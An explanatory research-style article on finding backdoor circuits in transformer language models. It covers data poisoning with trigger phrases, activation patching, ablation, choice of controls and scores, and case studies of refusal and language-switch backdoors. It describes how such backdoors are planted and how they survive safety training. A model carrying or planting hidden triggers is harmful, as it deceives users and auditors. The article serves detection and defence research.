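# Locating backdoor circuits in transformer language models

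## Backdoors, transformer components and what it means to locate a mechanism

A backdoor in a language model is a planted rule that makes the model produce a chosen behaviour when its input contains a trigger: a word, a phrase or some other pattern. On inputs without the trigger the model behaves normally. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, built one around the phrase "Current year: 2024". Their training data pair a request for a scrambled-egg algorithm with an ordinary numbered recipe. When "Current year: 2024" stands in front of the same request, the data pair it with a refusal: "I am sorry. I cannot help with that." After fine-tuning, the models gave that refusal on every triggered request in a sample of 256, and never without the trigger. (The machine-learning conference ICML published the work in 2026 as *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*.)

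The method is data poisoning, which means tampering with part of a model's training data. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models of about seven billion parameters, Llama-2-7B-chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each on 1,000 examples at a poisoning rate of 10%. Training minimised a weighted sum of the errors on normal and poisoned examples. To do well on both, a model must learn to make its answer depend on the phrase. Training could adjust the weight matrices of every layer, so the procedure doesn't determine where in the network that dependence ends up, and it has to be located by experiment.

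A trigger need not be a single fixed string. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) lists backdoors that respond to small strings scattered across a conversation, and one that activates when the model is fine-tuned. Models can also learn a looser rule than the attacker intended. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger activated backdoors in the same two chat models, and that moving the trigger within the prompt made little difference. A researcher who traces the response to one exact phrase may therefore be studying only one of several inputs that activate the mechanism.

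The usual measure of a backdoor is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behaviour appears. Studies differ in how they score this. For the refusal backdoor, Yu and colleagues check whether the reply contains the exact planted sentence, so a refusal in other words counts as a failed attack. For a second backdoor, which makes the model comply with harmful requests, they count a reply as a success if it contains no phrase from a list of typical refusals. Lamparth and Reuel (2023) planted a trigger for toxic text in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, an early attempt to reverse-engineer a backdoor mechanism. They defined ASR as the average toxicity probability that a classifier assigned to the outputs, so their ASR of 0.29 does not mean that 29% of the outputs were toxic.

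One reason to locate a backdoor is that more training does not reliably remove it. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which standard safety training failed to remove deliberately planted behaviours. If a small, separable part of the network implements the backdoor, an engineer could edit that part without changing the rest. If the backdoor uses parts that ordinary language also needs, editing them will damage ordinary language too. It therefore matters what researchers have actually found when they report a location.

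### Following one prompt through the model

Suppose the backdoored Llama model receives the triggered scrambled-egg request. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an embedding table replaces each token with a vector of 4,096 numbers. From here on every token position has its own running vector, the residual stream. The model has 32 layers, each with an attention module and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), and both modules change the residual stream only by adding to it. At any one position the update is

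`h_i = h_(i-1) + a_i + m_i`

where `h_i` is the residual stream after layer i, `a_i` is the attention output and `m_i` is the MLP output, which the MLP computes from `h_(i-1) + a_i`. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step before each module.)

The attention module consists of heads that work in parallel, 32 per layer in this model. At a given position, a head assigns a weight to that position and to each earlier one. It adds up the vectors it finds there in those proportions and writes a projection of the sum into the residual stream. Its output at position t is

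`W_O W_V Σ_s A(t,s) x(s)`

where `x(s)` is the vector at position s, `A(t,s)` is the attention weight, and `W_V` and `W_O` are the head's own matrices for reading and writing. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, point out that the module's total output is just the sum of its heads' outputs. That is convenient for experiments, because a researcher can subtract one head's contribution and keep those of its neighbours in the layer.

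An MLP applies a nonlinear function to the vector at one position and adds the result back at the same position, so only attention heads can carry information about "Current year: 2024" from the front of the prompt to the end. The information has to get there because the model predicts its next token from the last position, the only one from which attention can reach the whole prompt. At that position, an unembedding matrix converts the final vector into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. The trigger changes the highest-scoring token from one that begins a recipe, such as "Scrambled", to "I", the start of the refusal. The model appends the token it chooses and repeats the process for the next one.

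The switch therefore involves at least three jobs: recognising the phrase, bringing a signal to the last position, and changing the logits there. "Current", "year" and "2024" are all common in harmless text, so the model has to recognise their combination. Different components might do the three jobs, or one component might do most of them.

The final vector at a position equals the token's embedding plus the sum of all attention and MLP outputs at that position. This sum is not enough to determine each component's importance, because a head may barely change the logits directly but produce output that a later MLP depends on. Finding such a head requires an intervention.

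### Circuits, necessity and sufficiency

A circuit is the subset of a model's components, with the connections between them, that carries out a behaviour. Definitions differ on whether it must be the smallest such subset. Kulumba and colleagues define a circuit as a minimal subgraph. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, treat it as a collection of responsible components and say that researchers typically don't claim to have found the smallest one. The looser definition fits practice better, since few searches rule out every smaller subset. A published circuit may therefore include parts that don't contribute to the behaviour.

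Finding information about the trigger in a component does not show that the component causes the backdoor behavior. Yu and colleagues trained simple classifiers on their models' internal vectors, and from layer 1 onwards these classifiers distinguished triggered prompts from normal ones with 90 to 100% accuracy. A difference in the input changes the vectors almost everywhere downstream, whether or not the model uses that information. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, studied models whose trigger switches the output language. Some features in the attention and MLP outputs fired reliably on triggered prompts, yet removing them rarely stopped the switch and activating them rarely caused it. Such features might help an auditor flag suspicious inputs, but they are poor targets for editing.

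A part of a model is causally necessary for a behaviour if removing it stops the behaviour, and sufficient if it produces the behaviour when everything else starts from control values, taken from a matched run without the trigger. Researchers test for both by ablation, which replaces a component's output with zero, an average or a control value, and by activation patching, which copies an activation from one run into another.

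Neither necessity nor sufficiency implies the other, and Heimersheim and Nanda explain why with two logic gates. Suppose that in the refusal backdoor, one head brings a signal for "Current year" to the last position, another brings a signal for "2024", and a later neuron fires only if both arrive. Removing either head stops the refusal, so each is necessary, but inserting either signal alone into a control run does nothing, so neither is sufficient. If each head instead brings a complete signal and the neuron fires if either arrives, each head is sufficient and neither is necessary. A study that only removed heads one at a time would miss both heads in the second case, and a study that only inserted their signals one at a time would miss both in the first.

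Real models contain something like the second arrangement. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which are normally idle for a task but take over when another head fails. In one study they cite, the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. A head that looks only 30% as important as it is will usually still be detected, though it may rank lower than it should.

Another of their examples gives a further reason for caution about sufficiency. In a toy model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", an early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron turns the combination into the answer. Restoring the neuron's output alone brings "Prize" back, even though the head and both embeddings are also necessary, because that output already includes the results of the earlier computation. Similarly, copying the whole final vector at the last position from a triggered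 run will always reproduce the first token of the refusal. The later a sufficient part lies in the model, the less one can infer from its sufficiency about how the model recognised the trigger.

Lamparth and Reuel are candid on this score: they call their own results empirical and "not necessary and sufficient".

### Directions and rank

So far a "part" has meant a head or an MLP. A direction is a finer part, defined by a unit vector u in the space of activations. The component of a state h along u is the dot product u·h, a single number. An experimenter can erase this component by replacing h with `h − (u·h)u`, or push the state along u by adding a multiple of u. If a backdoor depended on one such number, it would be very easy to switch on and off.

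The rank of a linear map is the number of independent directions in its output. A rank-one map computes a single number from its input and writes it along a single direction. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one maps, and its rank is the smallest number of them needed. Elhage and colleagues note that a head typically works in a space of 64 or 128 dimensions. The Llama model's heads use 128, so the combined matrix `W_O W_V` has rank at most 128, although it acts on vectors of 4,096 numbers. A head can therefore write to only a small part of the residual stream, but that part can still include many independent directions.

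A head's rank only limits how many dimensions its output can span across all possible inputs. A head of rank 128 might respond to the trigger along one direction and use the other 127 for unrelated text. Finding the dimension of a backdoor signal therefore requires measuring it on triggered prompts, since the shape of the weight matrices doesn't determine it.

### Three senses of "compact"

Researchers who call a backdoor mechanism sparse or localized may mean that it involves few components, that it passes through few token positions, or that its signal occupies few dimensions. These are separate claims, and a small invented case shows how one can be true without the others.

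Suppose that only three dimensions of the residual stream matter for the refusal, and that a later MLP has one neuron for each. Each neuron fires when its coordinate exceeds 0.5, and the model refuses if any of them fires. On triggered prompts, a single head writes (1, 0, 0) for recipe requests, (0, 1, 0) for coding requests and (0, 0, 1) for translation requests, always at the last position. Although this mechanism uses only one head and one position, erasing a single direction cannot remove it. Erasing a unit vector u from the state leaves `1 − u_k²` in the active coordinate k. To stop all three neurons from firing, each `u_k²` would have to be at least 0.5, but the three squares sum to 1. Subtracting the head's average output, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), also fails because it leaves 2/3 in the active coordinate. Methods that summarise heads by their averages, such as the backdoor vector of Yu and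 colleagues, may fail for the same reason.

If ten heads replace that head and each writes 0.1 along the first dimension on every triggered prompt, the total is 1 and the model refuses. Removing one head leaves 0.9, and the model still refuses. Inserting one head's output into a control run gives 0.1, and the model still doesn't refuse. No head is necessary or sufficient by itself, so a search that tests heads one at a time by whether the model refuses would find none of them. But erasing the first dimension stops every refusal.

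Positions vary independently of both components and directions. A single head could write along one direction at ten positions, and a later head could pick up the signal from any of them. Cleaning one position would then leave the signal intact at the other nine.

Studies of ordinary language behaviour suggest that these cases are not isolated. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, split the matrices of heads and MLPs into orthogonal rank-one terms and learned which terms a task needs. They found several overlapping subfunctions inside single heads, including "name movers", which earlier work had described as only copying a name to the output. The finding that one head can involve more than one direction seems safer than the exact count of subfunctions, because the split produces orthogonal directions whether or not the model's own functions are orthogonal, and the researchers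 could not interpret all of those directions.

There is also evidence that a single mechanism can span several attention heads. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) broke the weights of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter model into rank-one pieces, trained so that only a few matter on any given input. In the attention layers, a piece typically spanned several heads. *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) offers a geometric account of how heads can share directions, in which specialisation does not shrink the space an individual head writes into, and the heads' combined output loses rank when their spaces line up.

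The extent of such overlap can partly be measured. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) reports that 39.1% of the dimensions of attention outputs are enough to recover over 99% of the prediction quality lost by deleting those outputs, compared with 95.3% for MLP outputs. Attention outputs are therefore more compressible, but in a model with 4,096 dimensions, 39.1% would still be about 1,600. General compressibility thus gives little reason to expect one direction for any particular behaviour.

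Just before the unembedding, a single direction always accounts for a backdoor's effect on the choice between two given tokens, so finding one there proves little. The difference between the logits for "I" and "Scrambled" is the dot product of the final, rescaled vector with one fixed vector, the difference between those tokens' rows of the unembedding matrix. The claim that a backdoor acts through a single direction is informative only earlier in the model, where nonlinear modules still lie between the signal and the output.

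Kulumba and colleagues traced a backdoor in Gaperon-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, in which a three-word Latin trigger switches the output from English to French. Once early heads have gathered the trigger tokens, the signal runs through the last position alone, and corrupting that position at any layer abolishes the switch. The gathering itself is spread across many heads, none of which accounts for more than about 3% of the effect, and the ten strongest together account for 20 to 25%. How localized the mechanism looks therefore depends on whether one counts heads or positions, and neither count gives the number of dimensions the signal needs.

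## Setting up a patching experiment: inputs, corruption and score

The 3% figure for the strongest single head in Gaperon-8B comes from activation patching. Kulumba and colleagues copied each head's output from a triggered run into a control run and measured how far the model's preference moved towards French. This figure depends partly on which control they chose and how they scored the output. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared such choices on ordinary language tasks, in models without backdoors. They found that different choices could lead researchers to identify different components as responsible for the same behaviour.

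### The procedure

A patching experiment on one prompt takes three forward passes:

1. Run the model on the triggered prompt and save the activations under study.
2. Run the model on a control prompt, which matches the triggered one but lacks a working trigger, and record the output.
3. Run the control prompt again, but overwrite one activation with its saved value from the triggered run. The model computes everything after that point from the altered state. Score the result against the outputs of the first two passes.

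The experimenter then repeats the third pass for the next head, MLP or position. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with large parts, such as the whole residual stream at one layer and position, then moving to smaller ones. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes many of these variants as copying a subspace of the activations. Under that description, the smallest version of the experiment copies only the component along a single direction.

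Copying from the triggered run into the control run, which many papers call "denoising", tests whether a part is sufficient to restore the planted behaviour. Copying from the control run into the triggered run ("noising") tests whether the part is necessary for that behaviour. As the logic-gate examples showed, searching in only one direction can miss much of a circuit.

The two tests are easy to confuse because papers use the word "clean" in opposite ways. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied the French and German triggers in three sizes of Gaperon, and their "clean" input contains the real trigger. For Yu and colleagues, a "clean" input has no trigger. Kulumba and colleagues use the word for the triggered pass when they explain patching, but for a prompt without the trigger when they list their test inputs. "Patching clean into corrupted"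 can therefore describe either test, and a reader who assumes the wrong meaning will mistake evidence of sufficiency for evidence of necessity.

### The recovery formula

A raw change in the output is hard to compare across prompts, so many studies express it as a percentage of the gap between the two unpatched runs:

`recovery (%) = 100 × (patched − control) / (triggered − control)`

Each term is a score of the model's output. Kulumba and colleagues use a logit difference, which is the average logit of a set of French indicator tokens minus the average logit of a set of English ones, both at the last position. A positive value means the model favours French.

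In their experiments, the triggered runs had a median logit difference of about +5.5. Replacing the trigger with random common English words lowered the median to −2.4, a gap of 7.9. Suppose that patching one part into this control run raises the logit difference to +1.6. The gain is 4.0, so the recovery is 4.0 / 7.9, or 51%. With random noise in place of the trigger, the median was −0.9 and the gap was 6.4, so the same gain would count as 62.5% recovery. The head with 3% recovery, measured against the noise control, moved the logit difference by only about 0.2.

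To test the opposite direction, Kulumba and colleagues start from the triggered run, insert a control activation and report 100 minus the recovery, which they call "mitigation". It reaches 100% when the logit difference falls to the control value and exceeds 100% when it falls further. For example, if the control value is −0.9 and the altered triggered run falls to −1.4, the mitigation is 108%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise notes that recovery can fall outside the range from 0 to 100%, because an intervention may overshoot or push the model in the wrong direction.

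The formula becomes unreliable when the two unpatched runs give nearly the same output. Kulumba and colleagues ran into this problem when they repeated their MLP experiment with a scrambled trigger, which barely affects the model. The two baselines were −0.76 and −1.01, only 0.25 apart, so a random fluctuation of 0.1 would have counted as 40% recovery. They therefore reported raw logit differences for that test.

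### Choosing the control input

The simplest control, which Yu and colleagues use, is the same prompt without the trigger. Removing "Current year: 2024" shortens the prompt, so the positions in the two runs no longer line up. Yu and colleagues avoid this by patching only at the last position, which every prompt has. A second problem is that removing the phrase also removes a date and a statement in front of the request. A head that responds to any date, or to any such statement, will therefore behave differently in the two runs, and the comparison alone doesn't distinguish it from a head that recognises the planted phrase.

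Lasnier and colleagues dealt with both problems by replacing the real trigger with a fake one. For each language, they built ten fake Latin triggers that matched the real trigger's token count, both in total and per word. In both runs, an odd Latin phrase follows the English text, but only the real trigger activates the backdoor. Using ten fakes reduces the risk that the result reflects a peculiarity of one of them.

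Matching the inputs this closely limits what the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda describe patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". This finds the parts that distinguish the two people, but not the parts that prepare the model to name a country, since those work the same way in both runs. Similarly, if Gaperon had a head that reacted to any Latin phrase and the backdoor relied on it, an experiment with a fake Latin trigger as the control would miss that head. A trigger-free control would reveal it, but also other parts that have nothing to do with the backdoor, so it seems sensible to run both.

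Scrambling the trigger is stricter still, because it changes only the order of the tokens. It works only if the model's response depends on that order, which should be checked first. Gaperon's trigger has three words of three tokens each. When Kulumba and colleagues rearranged the words but kept each one whole, four of the five new orders still caused the switch about 96% of the time, and the fifth, a complete reversal, did so about 70% of the time. Rearranged words would therefore have been a poor control. Shuffling all nine tokens worked much better, with 12% of the shuffled prompts still favouring French, compared with 98% of the triggered ones.

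They used the shuffled trigger mainly to repeat whole experiments, putting it in place of the real one. All 128 heads in layers 3 to 6 then had effects near zero, so the small effects found with the real trigger are unlikely to have come from the procedure itself or from the mere presence of those nine tokens.

### Noise or real words

A control can also replace each trigger embedding with Gaussian noise, which keeps the prompt's length and surrounding text unchanged. Kulumba and colleagues scaled the noise to the standard deviation of the embedding table. This method needs no hand-made fake triggers and works for any prompt. But no real token has such an embedding, so the model receives an input unlike anything in its training.

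Zhang and Nanda found signs in 2023 that noise can damage more than the information under study. In one test, they gave GPT-2 small sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the correct answer is "Mary". Certain attention heads copy the name to the output, and on normal prompts they gave the correct name an average of 0.58 of their attention. When Zhang and Nanda made the control by swapping one name for another, these heads still attended mainly to one name. When they used noise instead, the heads divided their attention almost evenly between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21.

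The damage also changed the patching results. Another group of heads steers the heads that copy the name. Restoring this group's outputs brought back the full logit difference in the name-swap control (1.04, where 1 is full recovery), but less than half in the noise control (0.49). In a test of factual recall in the larger GPT-2 XL, the peak in the MLP effects was two to five times higher with noise than with real tokens. On some arithmetic tasks, though, the real-token control gave the sharper peak. Zhang and Nanda recommended real tokens wherever a suitable replacement exists.

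Heimersheim and Nanda note that noise can also be too weak. At a noise level only slightly below that used in the study that popularised the method, a model could still give the right answer, and the control run would then contain part of the behaviour it should lack.

Kulumba and colleagues tested how much this choice matters for a backdoor. Their main experiments used noise as the control, which was supposed to make the model continue in English. When they read the outputs, however, 6 of 10 cases contained degenerate text such as repeated characters, code fragments and HTML tags. They therefore built a second control that replaces the trigger's embeddings with those of words drawn at random from a pool of 50 common words, such as "the", "of" and "and". They then repeated nine of their measurements under both controls on the same 30 prompts, with five random draws for each.

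The largest reported disagreement between the two controls came early in the model, at layer 3, where restoring the residual stream at the last position gave 1% recovery under noise and 47% under common words. At layers 7, 15 and 31 the controls agreed within about 3 percentage points, as they did for the MLP in the last layer.

Kulumba and colleagues attribute the gap at layer 3 to computation in later layers. At layer 3, the last position holds only part of the trigger signal, and heads in layers 4 to 7 still read from the other trigger positions. Corruption with noise leaves meaningless values at those positions, which disrupts the computation even though the last position has its correct value. Corruption with common words keeps the surrounding positions coherent enough for the restored signal to survive. By layer 7 the signal is largely complete, so the other positions matter much less.

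The difference between 47% and 1% can't be explained by the denominator, which is the distance between the triggered and control runs. The median distance was smaller under noise, although Kulumba and colleagues had worried that noise would increase it and so inflate the percentages. A larger distance would in fact lower the percentage for any given gain. Going by the medians, 47% corresponds to a gain of about 3.7 in logit difference, and 1% to a gain of less than 0.1.

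They conclude that the structure of the circuit does not depend on the control. That seems right for the later layers, but it is less clear for where the signal arrives. They place the steepest part of the recovery curve at layers 4 and 5, yet with common words as the control, nearly half of the effect has already returned at layer 3. The comparison includes only five layers, too few to locate the rise exactly, so it is safer to say that the signal arrives by about layer 7.

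### Choosing the score

Lasnier and colleagues score the first token of a known French or German continuation. If y is that token, the effect of a part is

`Δ = log p(y | control input, with patch) − log p(y | control input)`

The logarithm makes small effects visible because a rise in probability from 0.001 to 0.01 counts as much as one from 0.1 to 1. However, the score measures the probability of only one word, so a patch that makes the model start a French sentence with a different word may raise the score little. A patch that only suppresses the most likely English words will also raise the score somewhat. Averaging over many passages, as Lasnier and colleagues do, makes the score depend less on individual words but doesn't correct for the effect of suppressing English words.

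A logit difference between two sets of words measures more directly which language the model prefers. When scores disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda trust logit differences most. The logits are close to a linear function of the final residual stream, so a component that contributes a fixed amount changes the logit difference by roughly the same amount whatever the other components do. But Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

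A patch that only damages the model can still score as partial recovery on the logit difference. If a patch breaks the model so that every token gets the same logit, the difference between French and English becomes zero. Against the common-word control at −2.4, that counts as 2.4 / 7.9, or 30% recovery, although the model has received no French signal. Against the noise control it counts as 14%. The 47% at layer 3 is above both levels, but a result of 20 or 30% could come entirely from damage. Looking at the French and English logits separately shows whether the French logit rose.

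Neither of these scores suits a backdoor that makes the model produce a whole sentence. For the refusal backdoor, Yu and colleagues take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is the probability of the complete refusal raised to the power 1/n, where n is the number of tokens. They then subtract the same quantity for the unpatched run. Without the exponent, longer outputs would have much lower scores.

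The normalised score can be misleading because the model computes each token's probability given the earlier tokens of the refusal. For example, the first token of a ten-token refusal beginning "I am sorry" might have a probability of 0.0001 in the control run. The other nine tokens follow almost automatically, so their probabilities might be close to 1. The score is then 0.0001^(1/10), or about 0.40. If patching a head raises the first token's probability to 0.01, the score rises to 0.63, but the model would still produce the refusal only about once in a hundred attempts. The score is therefore useful for ranking heads, but its size is a poor guide to how often the backdoor would fire.

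Yu and colleagues used a score based on the target sentence's token probabilities instead of attack success rate (ASR) because it is faster to compute. To compute ASR, the model has to generate its reply one token at a time, so a ten-token refusal takes ten successive passes. When the target sentence is known in advance, a single pass gives all ten probabilities. This saves considerable time when testing about a thousand heads on many prompts.

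Another disadvantage of ASR in a search is that it scores each reply as either a success or a failure. In the earlier example of ten heads that each supply a tenth of the signal, inserting any one of them leaves ASR at zero. Conversely, if nine of the ten contributions are already present, the last head will seem to produce the whole effect. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend continuous scores for finding components and accept discrete ones for confirming a finished circuit, where the question is whether the behaviour occurs. Even then, ASR can mislead as a measure of removal if it counts only the exact planted sentence.

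Zhang and Nanda describe another problem with using plain probability as the score, which is that it can miss heads that suppress the behaviour under study. If the control run already gives the target a probability of 0.03, patching in such a head can lower the score by 0.03 at most, which is easy to mistake for noise. A working backdoor makes this worse, because the planted output should have a probability near zero without the trigger. Logit differences avoid this problem because they have no lower bound.

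A second score takes almost no extra compute once the patched pass is done, so there is little reason to rely on just one. If patching a head raises the logit difference but not the log probability of any French word, the patch has probably damaged the model's computation.

### One prompt's activations or an average

The third pass can insert either the activation from the matching triggered prompt or an average over many triggered prompts. Lasnier and colleagues used averages to search for heads that respond consistently to the trigger, and matching prompts to follow the signal through layers and positions. Yu and colleagues averaged each head's output at the last position over 96 triggered prompts and inserted the average into runs on trigger-free prompts.

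Averaging removes the details of individual prompts, which helps if the trigger adds the same vector every time. If the trigger's effect depends on the request, averaging can cancel the signal. For example, a head that writes +1 for half of the prompts and −1 for the other half has an average of zero, even if it is important to the backdoor. A search with averages is therefore more likely to find heads whose trigger signal is nearly constant, which are also the heads most likely to fit a single backdoor vector. Finding such heads this way is weak evidence that the whole backdoor works through a single vector.

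Inserting a head's average output over triggered prompts adds the trigger's average effect, but it also removes any information specific to the current prompt from the head's output. Yu and colleagues compare the patched run only with the unmodified one, so their score combines the two effects. Comparing it also with a run that inserts the head's average over trigger-free prompts would separate them.

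### When a patched part clashes with its surroundings

Patching creates a mixture that neither run produced, because most of the model is processing the control prompt while one part has the output it computed for the triggered prompt. This led to a puzzling result in Gaperon. When Kulumba and colleagues patched MLP outputs one at a time into the noise control, the MLPs in layers 5 to 30 had negative effects, between −5% and −20%. Taken at face value, these effects would mean that almost every MLP in the middle of the model counteracts the switch to French.

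They attribute the negative values to a mismatch between the patched output and its surroundings. As an invented example, suppose that a later component promotes French most strongly when one coordinate of the residual stream equals 3, and that the score falls by one for each unit of distance from 3. In the triggered run, earlier heads write 5 and an MLP writes −2, so the coordinate is 3 and the score is 0. Without the MLP, the score would be −2. In the control run, the heads and the MLP all write 0, so the score is −3. Copying only the MLP's −2 into the control run moves the coordinate to −2 and the score to −5. The formula then gives a recovery of −67%, even though the MLP helps the backdoor when the trigger is present.

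An MLP that actually worked against French could produce the same negative number. Patching in the other direction distinguishes the two cases. If replacing that MLP's output in the triggered run weakens the switch, the MLP was contributing to it, and if the switch gets stronger, the MLP was opposing it. The explanation Kulumba and colleagues give is plausible but untested, because their middle-layer ablations replace the whole residual stream at the last position rather than the outputs of individual MLPs.

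Recovery percentages for single parts are not shares of a total. Twenty-six MLPs at −5% to −20% each would sum to between −130% and −520%. Positive effects don't simply add up either. Zhang and Nanda found that restoring several neighbouring MLP layers together typically gave a peak at least 20% higher than the sum of the separate effects. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites a result that such interaction effects grow with the distance between the original and patched activations, which is another reason to use closely matched controls.

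Inserted activations can clash with the rest of the run badly enough to ruin an experiment. Lamparth and Reuel tried patching on a toy model with three layers and 338,000 parameters that switches from positive to negative words after a trigger word. They took module outputs from runs on two positive words and inserted them into runs on a positive word and the trigger. The model lost almost all of its negative output, but they judged that the inserted activations had disrupted it too much for a firm conclusion, and relied on other methods.

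Some of this damage is measurable. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, warns that replacing an output with zero necessarily takes the model outside its normal range, and recommends reading such results alongside a check for unusual activations. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) uses a fuller check, comparing each altered activation with the original by the angle between them and the ratio of their lengths, then setting both against the natural variation across 3,000 trials. It also repeats the interventions at a neighbouring position, where the activations shifted by a similar amount but the effects on the output were very different. General disruption would not easily explain that difference. A backdoor study could run the same kind of control by patching a position or head that should have no role in the trigger.

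### When other components compensate

Ablation has the opposite problem, because removing a part that matters may have no visible effect. Lasnier and colleagues seem to have encountered this with French. They removed heads that ranked highly for both the trigger and ordinary language control, then compared the rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, with the rise from removing the same number of random heads. With German, removing the selected heads raised perplexity by roughly 0.2 to 50 more than removing random ones, depending on the model. With French, the 8B and 24B models showed almost no difference, even though patching had identified those heads as able to promote French.

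Lasnier and colleagues point to the large amount of French in Gaperon's training data, which probably gave the models redundant pathways that take over from the missing heads. This explanation fits the contrast with German, but they did not observe these pathways taking over. The score may also hide part of the effect, because perplexity covers the whole continuation, and after a few French words the model can infer the language from the text.

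Two kinds of redundancy could produce this result. Other heads may carry enough signal all along, or backup heads may compensate only after the head is removed. To tell these apart, an experimenter can remove the head while holding the suspected backups at their outputs from the unmodified triggered run. If the switch fails only under this restriction, the backups had been compensating. If it survives, the other heads probably had enough signal from the start, and the experimenter has to remove several of them together to find out which ones matter.

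## Testing whole modules: early MLP layers and token embeddings

Lamparth and Reuel also removed parts of the model one at a time and then together, but they removed whole attention and MLP modules. They experimented on two small GPT-2 models in 2023 and concluded that the MLPs in early layers, in combination with the embeddings of the trigger tokens, matter most for a backdoor. They used four kinds of test: mean ablation, the logit lens, causal patching and freezing weights during training. The results are less consistent with each other than the conclusion suggests, and the backdoor in the larger model was weak.

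### Two small models and their scores

The three-layer toy model has four attention heads per layer and a 64-dimensional residual stream. Its training data was word sequences without grammar, in which positive words follow positive words and negative words follow negative ones. One version used only these two sentiments, and another added neutral words. To plant the backdoor, Lamparth and Reuel changed 3% of the fine-tuning sequences so that negative words followed a chosen positive word, the trigger.

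Every word in this data has a known sentiment, so they could score the toy model by counting negative words. "Top-k negativity" is the share of negative words among the ten words with the highest logits. After a positive word and the trigger, it was 0.35 in the two-sentiment model and 0.23 in the three-sentiment model, compared with 0.01 after two ordinary positive words. So even before any intervention, most of the top ten words after the trigger were not negative.

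The larger model was GPT-2 Medium, with 355 million parameters, 24 layers and 1,024 dimensions. Lamparth and Reuel fine-tuned it on passages from books, 3% of which contained a three-word trigger phrase followed by a toxic sentence. Their ASR, the average toxicity probability with the trigger present, was 0.29, compared with an average of 0.03 without the trigger.

### Mean ablation

To mean-ablate a module, Lamparth and Reuel replaced its output on triggered inputs with its average output over benign and toxic inputs without the trigger. This removes everything the module computes about the current prompt, not only the trigger signal.

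In both toy models, replacing any one of the three MLPs reduced the negativity score after the trigger to zero. Replacing the layer-3 attention module lowered the score from 0.35 to 0.08 in the two-sentiment model but raised it from 0.23 to 0.50 in the three-sentiment model. Replacing layer 2's attention raised the score in both models, and replacing layer 1's made the output incoherent.

The zeros for the MLPs are hard to interpret because Lamparth and Reuel report this test only for inputs with the trigger. A model that could no longer produce negative words at all, even after other negative words, would also score zero.

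In GPT-2 Medium, ablating single modules in the first eight layers gave the following ASRs:

| Layer | Attention replaced by its mean | MLP replaced by its mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 7 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

The unedited model scored 0.29. Replacing the MLP in layer 2, 3, 4 or 6 cut this to between 0.13 and 0.19, while replacing an attention module after layer 1 never brought it below 0.23. Modules in layers 9 to 24 had no significant effect. The score fell to 0.00 for the first MLP, but this result is the least useful because ablating either module in layer 1 made the model's text incoherent, which left the toxicity classifier little to detect.

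This is the study's best evidence that early MLPs matter. The important layers are not quite consecutive, though, because the layer-5 MLP had no effect. The figures have no error bars, so the order of the four important MLPs is uncertain.

Lamparth and Reuel then replaced the MLPs of layers 2 and 3 together. Replacing them separately had lowered the ASR by 0.13 and 0.16, which add up to the original ASR of 0.29. Replacing both left the ASR at 0.12, barely below the 0.13 that remained after replacing layer 3 alone. The two contributions must therefore overlap, and these two modules don't account for the whole backdoor. For example, the layer-3 MLP might process the layer-2 MLP's output, while other components supply the remaining 0.12.

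### The logit lens

Mean ablation measures the effect of removing a module's contribution. The logit lens is a way to inspect the contribution itself, by applying the unembedding matrix to a vector from the middle of the model. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, explains that the matrix can score any vector in the residual stream, not only the final one. A token scores high if its row of the matrix points in a similar direction to the vector.

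In the three-sentiment toy model, Lamparth and Reuel applied the lens to each module's output at the trigger word's position. For the layer-1 MLP, all ten highest-scoring words were negative. For the layer-3 MLP, the share of negative words was 0.75. No attention head clearly favoured negative words; the highest share was 0.54, from a head in layer 1.

The layer-2 MLP scored zero, although ablating it had removed all negativity. Both can be true because the lens only detects what a module contributes directly to the logits. The layer-2 MLP may write something that promotes no negative word by itself but that the layer-3 MLP depends on. The lens is therefore most reliable at the end of the model. As Bulut notes, no layer comes between the last MLP and the logits, but two more layers can change or cancel what the toy model's first MLP writes.

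The share of negative words also doesn't measure how strongly a module pushes towards them. Dividing a module's output by 1,000 leaves the ranking of the words unchanged, so a module with a negligible contribution could still score 1.00. The lens results still fit the idea that the first and third MLPs push towards negative words.

### Why causal patching was inconclusive

The toy-model patching experiment tested necessity by inserting module outputs from positive word pairs into triggered runs. Its control is closer than that of mean ablation because toxic inputs don't enter the average. But patching any one of the three-sentiment model's six modules gave nearly the same result, reducing negativity from 0.23 to between 0.00 and 0.03.

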